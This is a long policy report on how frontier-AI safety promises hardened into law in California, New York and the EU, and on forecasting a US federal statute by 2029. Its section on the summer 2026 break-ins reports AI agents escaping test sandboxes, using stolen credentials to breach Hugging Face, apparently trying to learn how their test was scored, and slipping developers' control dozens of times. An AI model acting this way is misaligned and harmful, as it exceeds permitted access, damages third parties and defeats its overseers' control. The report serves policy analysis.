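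Two people should decide independently whether each text is binding. Memon and colleagues used two coders for 28 yes-or-no questions about the school guidance. The coders agreed 86 per cent of the time and scored 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then had an AI model check the results. It flagged 145 of 1,080 answers, and they accepted its correction in 60 cases, so the coders had left errors in about one answer in eighteen. "Binding" would be harder to code than most of those questions, as Colorado shows, so the dataset should include estimates under both readings wherever the coders disagree.

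A shared cut-off date can also mislead a model, a problem that *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) describes for medical predictions. A patient who joins a study late is observed for less time, so a model can learn to predict from signs of the joining date instead of signs of illness. Similarly, much guidance on AI agents dates from 2026 and has had little time to become binding. A model that doesn't account for this could underestimate how often guidance on agents becomes binding.

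The precision of the estimate depends more on the number of binding rules adopted so far than on the total number of entries. With 25 binding rules, the 95 per cent interval would run from about a third below the estimated lag to about a half above it, if the cases were independent. If states copied one another, more rules would be needed for the same precision.

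## How far has guidance for frontier AI already become binding?

Some guidance for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) has become binding, mostly as duties to publish. Companies that build these models began issuing voluntary safety policies in September 2023. California made such policies compulsory 27 months later, on 1 January 2026, and the European Union has required developers to evaluate their most powerful models since August 2025. No American statute yet sets a minimum level of safety for models.

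Unlike lawyers and doctors, AI developers are not legally required to hold a licence, and when they began making safety promises, no judge, editor or agency had to approve a model before the public could use it. With no such body to write a rule quickly, the move from guidance to binding rules has depended almost entirely on legislatures.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with no penalty for breaking them. The companies promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to report publicly what each model could and could not do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

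One part of the guidance became binding within six months. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect safety test results from developers of the largest models under the Defense Production Act of 1950. By late January 2024 the department was compelling companies to report. That September it proposed a regulation requiring regular reports, but never finalised it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the requirement, like several of the fastest rules in the professions, did not last.

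Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These frameworks name dangerous capabilities, such as real help in making a biological weapon, and set a threshold for each. The company tests its models against the thresholds, and if a model crosses one, it must strengthen its security and safeguards before going further.

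At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves.

A company can rewrite its own framework. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise that, regardless of what its rivals did, it would stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind.

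### California makes companies follow their own rules

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. SB 53's main duty came from existing industry practice. In the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), legislators wrote that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

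California's frontier AI law places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing their thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, protection of model weights and handling of risks from models they use only internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

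The words "comply with" are mainly what makes the guidance binding. Before 2026 a company that ignored its own framework risked its reputation, and now it also risks a fine. The company still chooses the framework's content, however. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill does not prescribe any particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. In the terms of Abbott and colleagues, obligation rose sharply while the company still decides how precise the rule will be. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of a breach by promising less. If it weakens its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but the state cannot refuse the change.

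Several duties had no close counterpart in the companies' promises. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The largest developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and it forbids developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

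Within nine months, a watchdog alleged a breach of the main duty in California's AI safety law. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models. An outside group can check for this kind of breach by comparing two public documents, but only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the campaign group's allegation is not a finding.

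### New York's bill lost its ban

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The ban closely resembled the Seoul promise, but a state could enforce it.

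New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, eighteen months after the legislature first passed it. Its central duty, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, is to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework, and most of the amendments bring the text into line with California's. The final version sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one.

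The act still adds to California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists new provisions on incident response, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight. The oversight provisions may prove the most important. The state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, gains broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Like Colorado's insurance commissioner, it will be able to add requirements without a new statute.

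In both states, legislators wrote into law what the leading companies already said they did, but mostly failed to require more. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits starting in 2030. Neither requirement became law.

### The European Union

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT's release and agreed on the text in December 2023, when Anthropic's framework was less than three months old. The EU therefore did not copy the basic duties for these models from company frameworks.

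The EU AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the nineteen other jurisdictions they mapped legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

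These duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine a developer for breaching them until 2 August 2026. Fines can now reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The lag from the White House commitments is therefore either 24 months, when the duty to evaluate became law, or 36 months, when breaches could first be punished. California's law was fully enforceable before the EU's.

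The code of practice that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 brought the company frameworks into EU regulation. It explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks signatories to write a framework with risk thresholds, much as companies had promised in Seoul, and to give it to the Commission. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code is therefore guidance, but it has indirect force because the Act is binding.

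Experts disagree about how far these duties change what developers do outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument that a company can keep the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. Others point out that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a less careful version for other markets would be expensive. The first argument fits the documentation duties, while the second fits testing and safeguards, which developers apply mainly before they sell a model.

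The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were delayed by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products were delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The duties for model developers took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the main high-risk duties will take effect 60 months after it.

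### Which promises became law

The table pairs each promise with the earliest lasting rule on the same conduct. Lags are in full months and, for unfinished cases, run to 5 December 2026.

| Conduct | Voluntary source | Binding rule | Lag in months | What the law added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write and publish a safety framework | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | California, January 2026; New York, January 2027 | 27; 39 | Penalty for not following it |
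| Publish a report on each new model | White House commitments, July 2023 | California, January 2026 | 29 | Fixed list of contents |
| Test for severe risks | White House commitments, July 2023 | EU, August 2025 | 24, or 36 to first possible fine | A general duty to evaluate |
| Protect model weights | White House commitments, July 2023 | EU, August 2025 | 24, or 36 to first possible fine | A general duty of cybersecurity |
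| Mark AI-generated content | White House commitments, July 2023 | EU, August 2026 | 36 | Covers every provider, not just signatories |
| Report incidents | G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | EU, August 2025; California, January 2026 | 21, or 33 to first possible fine; 26 | An official recipient; a fixed deadline in California |
| Let outsiders test models | White House commitments, July 2023 | None; California requires only disclosure of how far they took part | Over 40 | Not applicable |
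| Hold back a model that is too risky | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | None in the United States | Over 30 | New York removed its version |
| Protect employees who report dangers | None among these promises | California, January 2026 | 37 from ChatGPT's release | Entirely new |
| Report risks from internal use | None among these promises | California, January 2026 | 37 from ChatGPT's release | Entirely new |

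The promises that became law fastest placed little extra burden on the leading developers, because these companies were already keeping them or said they were. The two that have not become law in the United States would give someone outside the company a say over its models, or require it to give up a product.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the system had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The independent evaluator METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored.

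Other developers had similar cases. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins. Schwab and colleagues add that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems and people across ten evaluation runs.

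California's reporting duty had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI made its announcement, but it is poorly suited to these events. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require death, injury or the harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported harm on that scale from the break-ins. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and the developer was not running a test designed to provoke such deception. It is unclear whether a security test that gets out of control would qualify.

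SB 53 was written with disasters in mind, but the first serious incidents were near misses. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU Act that found neither a duty to report near misses nor a way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. The EU's voluntary code comes closer to covering what happened at Hugging Face, because it asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days.

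### What followed, and what was already under way

Several binding steps that came after July were not responses to the break-ins. The Commission's power to fine developers began twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, but that date was set in 2024. New York had settled its amendments in March. The FRONTIER Act was already a numbered bill in Congress, H.R. 9925, when Restrepo (2026) described it in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* on 27 July. That was six days after the announcement, too soon for the bill to have been drafted in response.

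The incidents changed the demands on Congress. On 15 September, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A day later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, sent the Senate a letter that cited the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that lets states go further. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none had reached the House floor.

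The first agreed response was voluntary. On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies' promises cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

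The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. Reuters reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that board reviews have a January date.

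The Accord is soft guidance because a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Four of its signatories promised outside testing in July 2023 and outside auditors 38 months later. The new text is firmer, since anyone can see on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. It also gives named companies specific tasks and provides for monitoring, which are two of Floridi's signs that guidance will lead to binding rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force, but the administration has set no date for doing so.

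### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November, just under four months after the company's announcement.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. It also says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of withholding details.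 No court has yet tested these allegations.

OpenAI responded that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesman also said California was singling it out over a problem found at "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That claim may help OpenAI with the public, but it is also an argument for a rule that covers every lab.

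The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, both far older than frontier AI. It does not cite SB 53, although the unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. Like Judge Castel in *Mata*, Bonta is applying old general duties to new conduct, so the suit does not count as hardening. If Bonta wins an order changing how OpenAI tests its models, the order will bind only OpenAI.

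The suit could still make guidance more binding indirectly. The state argues in part that OpenAI misled the public by promising safeguards and then failing to follow its own policies. If a court accepts that theory, companies will face legal risk when they break voluntary promises they have advertised, and the Accord's signatories would have more to lose than its text suggests.

### Three bills in Congress

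By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them for Transformer, a newsletter that favours strong regulation. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the White House had urged Congress in March to override them.

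| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval before release | Commerce secretary can block a model that fails government standards |
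| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Liability for a model's unintended acts against third parties |

The bills would make outside testing compulsory, more than three years after companies first promised it. MONITOR's licensing would be new in law, but Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases. If so, the administration already acts as an informal gatekeeper, without a published rule that developers could read or challenge.

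The SAFE AI Act goes furthest beyond voluntary practice. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, the stage at which the July break-ins happened. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow the center to ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

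The break-ins probably shaped parts of these texts, since the liability clause describes almost exactly what happened to Hugging Face, but they cannot explain the whole package. Trahan had written the original FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has not formally backed the revised version. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

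The developers are also trying to shape the law. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

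## How can the next binding rules for frontier AI be forecast?

A US federal statute with binding duties on frontier AI developers has about a one-in-three chance of being in force by the end of 2029, though any estimate from a quarter to a half is defensible. Another state law is far more likely. The federal estimate depends more on whether President Trump would sign a bill than on the history of the professions, but that history still helps in choosing a starting point. Forecasters call the past cases similar enough to base a forecast on a reference class.

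### Are the professions a fair comparison?

Rules for frontier AI have started much as rules in the professions did, with insiders writing the first standards because outsiders knew too little to do so. Harvard's anaesthetists wrote their own monitoring standards, and AI companies wrote their own safety frameworks, which California then required the largest developers to follow. Visible failures with a known culprit, such as the *Mata* brief and the Hugging Face break-in, also led rule-makers to take up both subjects.

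Frontier AI differs most from the professions in who makes the rules. The quickest AI rules in the professions came mostly from gatekeepers. AI developers have no licensing body, so the slower rules made by legislatures are the better guide. Those rules came from states, though, and a bill can fail at more points in Congress.

The number of parties also differs. An American Bar Association opinion addresses every lawyer in the country, while six companies signed the White House Accord. A regulator can easily watch six companies, but each can also lobby the president directly.

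National security concerns can help or hinder binding rules. President Biden used national security powers to compel safety reports within months, which no bar association could have done. But opponents can also argue that rules would help China. The technology is changing faster than in most earlier cases, so a law may soon be a poor fit, as SB 53's reporting duty was for the break-ins.

The professions are a reasonable guide to what a rule will contain, which is usually something leading practitioners already do. They are a much weaker guide to whether Congress will act.

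### Cars, medicines, aircraft and banks

Car safety may be the closest match to frontier AI. A few large American manufacturers sold cars without federal safety approval and relied on voluntary engineering standards. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in November 1965, and Congress passed a safety law the following September. The first federal standards applied to cars built from January 1968, sixteen months after the law.

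Other industries also got statutes soon after a shock. In autumn 1937 a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans. Congress passed a drug safety law in June 1938, after a bill had been stuck for five years. The federal aviation law came within nine months of the *Shenandoah* crash. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law after the financial crisis, came 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. But some duties in a quickly passed statute can take many years to apply. Dodd-Frank also ordered quality standards for home valuation software, which did not take effect until October 2025.

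These cases are well known because a law followed, so they overstate the chance of a federal AI law. The slowest took 22 months, so taken alone they would make a law almost certain by May 2028, counting from OpenAI's announcement in July 2026. But after the credit bureau Equifax lost the personal data of about 147 million Americans in 2017, Congress passed no general data security law in the next five years. The AI break-ins of 2026 also caused far less visible harm than a poisonous medicine or a banking collapse.

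### A procedure

The following steps work for any proposed rule:

1. Write an event that a stranger could settle as true or false. A good model is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*, which required both chambers to pass a bill and the president to sign it, or Congress to override his veto. The bill had to name AI and create binding requirements. Executive orders, regulations under existing law and money for research did not count.
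2. List the steps that remain and the shortest time each could take.
3. Take a base rate, the number of times such an event has happened per year in a reference class. Choose the class before working out the answer.
4. Adjust for the predictors, such as a recent failure, a ready text or an opponent with a veto.
5. Give a range by varying the assumption you trust least.
6. Name the news that would change the forecast, and by how much.

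### One event worked through

The forecast event occurs if, on 31 December 2029, a statute passed by Congress imposes at least one duty specifically on developers of the most capable AI models, that duty is in effect, and a federal body can penalise a breach.

Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress. A bill then needs a majority in the House, normally sixty votes to end debate in the Senate, and the president's signature. This can happen quickly. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images published without consent, became law in May 2025, four months after its reintroduction, and gave online platforms a year to set up a removal process. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that sponsors turned a discussion draft into the FRONTIER Act in seven weeks. The date a law's duties begin may matter more than the vote. Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would begin 18 months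 after enactment, so the president would have to sign it by the end of June 2028 for them to apply by the end of 2029.

As of 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers publishers and platforms, not model developers. According to *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, the previous Congress had more than 150 AI bills and passed none. The base rate is therefore zero federal laws binding model developers in the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release.

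Zero is a poor estimate of the future chance, since every kind of law had to be passed for the first time. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials. With no successes in four years, the estimate is (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or about 17 per cent a year. Counting ten years instead of four lowers it to about 8 per cent.

Take 15 per cent a year purely as an illustration. The chance of no law in a given year is then 85 per cent, and the chance of at least one over three years is

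1 − 0.85³ = 1 − 0.61 = 39 per cent

If procedure rules out the first year, two years remain:

1 − 0.85² = 1 − 0.72 = 28 per cent

A law whose duties start a year after signature gives the same 28 per cent, because a signature in 2029 would come too late.

The base rate needs adjusting because it comes from years in which Congress had little appetite for such a law. The Republican-led Congress mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it (AsiaOne, 2026, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*). The Democrats won both chambers in November. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the next morning that they might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to end debate in the Senate. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*,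 argues that her party cannot wait until 2028 to pass guardrails.

The president is the harder obstacle. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. He writes for the Cato Institute, which shares that preference, but he is right about the votes. If every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even on Hashim's numbers, that would require eleven Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

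A flat annual rate cannot show this, so it is better to split the event into parts. The following percentages are judgments, not measurements:

- There is a 65 per cent chance that Congress sends President Trump a qualifying bill in 2027 or 2028.
- If it does, there is a 50 per cent chance that he signs it or Congress overrides him.
- If the bill becomes law, there is an 85 per cent chance that a duty applies by the end of 2029.
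- If no such bill has become law by the end of 2028, there is a 10 per cent chance that the next president signs one in 2029 and it takes effect that year.

The main route gives 0.65 × 0.50 × 0.85, or 27.6 per cent. The late route adds 10 per cent of the remaining 67.5 per cent, or 6.8 percentage points. The total is about 34 per cent.

The assumption about the president's signature is the least certain. Lowering it from 50 to 30 per cent reduces the total to 25 per cent, and raising it to 75 per cent increases the total to 47 per cent.

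Hashim is more optimistic and expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027, partly because Republicans will feel freer to defy the president and AI companies will soften their opposition. He also thinks the defeat could lead Trump to sign a bill he would have refused a year earlier. Raising the first two percentages to 90 and 70 to match his view gives 57 per cent. But Hashim wrote within hours of the election for a newsletter that favours strong regulation, and a large House majority cannot override a veto by itself.

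A public promise from Trump to sign a particular bill would raise the estimate to about 59 per cent. A firm veto threat would lower it to about 12 per cent, assuming a 5 per cent chance that Congress overrides the veto or Trump changes his mind. A two-year delay before a bill's duties start would also lower the estimate, even if the bill passed easily. An AI accident that killed people would make both a bill and a signature more likely. Companies' compliance with the Accord matters less, and its effect is unclear, because hiring the auditors on time could reduce the pressure for a law or provide a model for one.

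### Changing the class or the definition

The table shows how much the forecast changes depending on what the forecaster counts. Each forecast assumes a constant annual rate over three years, except where noted.

| What is counted | Record used | Chance by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal statutes on AI developers, since 2016 | None in ten years | 23% |
| The same, since ChatGPT | None in four years | 42% |
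| American rule-makers on AI in litigation, still waiting after four years | 10 to 34% a year, depending on the method | 27 to 71% |
| Statutes after famous disasters | All passed within 22 months | Near 100%, because the cases were chosen for their outcome |
| Federal statute or executive order with a safety duty | One in four years, Biden's reporting requirement | 70% |
| Any federal statute on harmful uses of AI | TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Already happened |
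| Federal statute, by the steps above | Judgment | 34% |

The forecast depends as much on the definition of a binding rule as on the reference class. Including executive orders doubles the step-by-step estimate, because a president can issue one alone, though the next president can revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's. A narrower definition, such as a statute that lets the government block a model's release, would lower the estimate. All three proposals in Congress contain that power, but New York's legislators dropped a similar ban. If half of all successful bills kept the power, the chance of such a statute would be about 17 per cent.

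### Why another state law is more likely

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* counts three state laws that impose duties on frontier developers. Three laws in the four years since ChatGPT's release is a rate of 0.75 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next three years is 1 − e^(−2.25), or 89 per cent.

That is more than twice the federal figure, mainly because fifty legislatures can each try, so a bill that fails in one state can still pass in another, whereas a failure in Washington ends the attempt for months. A state bill does not need the president's signature, and its sponsors can copy a text that the leading developers already follow. The calculation treats the state laws as independent. They plainly borrow from one another, but this makes another law easier to pass. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that the Democrats also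 made large gains at state level.

The main risk to these forecasts is federal pre-emption, by which a national law displaces state ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year pre-emption clause in the Great American AI Act, the draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew. DLA Piper thinks the clause could displace all three state frontier laws. The proposals now in Congress would spare stronger state laws, but a president who wants pre-emption could refuse to sign a bill without it. A federal law would then fulfil one forecast and might remove the state rules on which the other depends.

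Courts are a smaller risk to state AI laws than forecasters thought. An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. In early 2026, the crowd at Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) gave a 72 per cent chance that a judge would block at least part of California's frontier AI law by that date. No judge appears to have done so. In March, a federal judge refused to block a different California law, on disclosing training data, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Insurance Journal, 2026).

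Binding audit standards seem about as likely as not, which puts them between the two events. The Accord's audits are voluntary, but New York's financial regulator will soon be able to write rules for frontier developers. If it took as long as Colorado's insurance commissioner did, two years and four months from the signing of the law, it would have a regulation by July 2028. The regulator may have other priorities, though, and developers may dispute its power to require audits.

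### What the forecasting platforms have said

Several websites publish running forecasts on AI law. Metaculus combines probabilities that its visitors enter. Traders bet play money on Manifold and real money on Polymarket and Kalshi. A price of 23 cents on a bet that pays one dollar implies a chance of about 23 per cent.

Careful forecasters did well on the questions about 2025. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the crowd put the chance of a federal AI law at about 4 per cent in May 2025 and 1 per cent when the question closed. No such law passed. On a similar question, Metaculus forecasters went from 5 per cent in August (Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025)) to 1 per cent in November (Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025)). Polymarket's question on an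 AI safety bill also settled as "no" (Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*).

Manifold's traders were much less accurate. In 2024 they gave a 45 per cent chance that the United States would regulate AI development by the end of 2025, according to Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models*. The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. For something that doesn't happen, a 1 per cent forecast scores 0.0001 and a 45 per cent forecast scores 0.20, while always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. But it takes little skill to forecast "no" a few months before a deadline when no bill is close to passing.

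The forecasts for 2026 were close together:

- In summer 2026, 820 Metaculus forecasters gave a 21 per cent chance of a federal AI safety statute or executive order that year (Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*).
- Manifold's traders gave the same question 26 per cent in the spring. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* sets out the test, which is at least one new safety requirement on a private company that develops or deploys AI.
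- Kalshi's price implied 26 per cent for AI regulation becoming law by 1 January 2027, according to Octagon AI, which sells market analysis.
- Polymarket's price for a safety bill before 2027 stood at 23 cents in Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, after falling seven points in a day on about $150 of trading.

By 5 December Congress had passed no such statute. The agreement between platforms is weaker evidence than it seems, because traders can see the prices on other platforms and $150 is enough to move the price on one of them.

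The platforms' forecasts for later years differ widely. In early 2026 Manifold's traders gave an 82 per cent chance that the United States would require testing of frontier models by 2028 (Manifold's *Will the US require a license*). Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a federal law, regulation or order mandating safety checks before 20 January 2029 at 35 per cent in August 2025 and 25 per cent that November. They put the chance of a formal government veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028 at 10 per cent (Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025)).

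Metaculus deserves more weight than Manifold here. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* had very few traders, who put the chance of a national safety law at 69 per cent before 2029 but 66 per cent before 2030. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because any law in force before 2029 is also in force before 2030. The same traders had given such a law a 34 per cent chance before 2026. However, all the Metaculus figures for later years date from before the break-ins and the midterms, so they are probably too low now.

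Expert panels have produced less. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gathered about twenty forecasters and specialists for two days to assess AI policies. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers rated the results as having "low to moderate resilience", meaning new information could easily change them.

### Are such forecasts worth making?

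Congress has never passed a law of this kind, so the base rate depends on a correction formula and an arbitrary start date. Political shocks can also overturn a forecast within a day. Hashim says the Democrats won more seats than almost anyone had predicted, so a forecast of AI law made in October 2026 probably assumed a smaller Democratic majority, or none. Even if a rule is adopted, it may not last, as happened with Biden's reporting requirement and the health department's transparency rule.

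The objection about repeal is the easiest to answer, because forecasters can define the event to require that the duty still be in force on a later date. That is a different, less likely event and should have its own forecast. Shocks are harder to handle, but splitting a forecast into steps at least makes clear which probability a shock should change. For example, the midterms raised the chance that a bill reaches the president but left the president able to veto it, a distinction that a single annual rate would not show.

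Because there are few past cases, forecasts should give wide ranges. Comparisons between events are more reliable than the individual figures. For example, another state law remains more likely than a federal statute on almost any reasonable assumptions. People who don't state a forecast usually still rely on one. WilmerHale is already telling AI companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, advice that depends on a view of what legislators and state attorneys general will do.

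The sceptic's strongest argument is about the track record. The settled questions had short deadlines and all resolved "no", so they cannot show whether anyone can predict the year in which a law passes. Better tests will come when the Metaculus question on a government veto closes at the end of 2027 and its question on safety checks reaches its deadline in January 2029.
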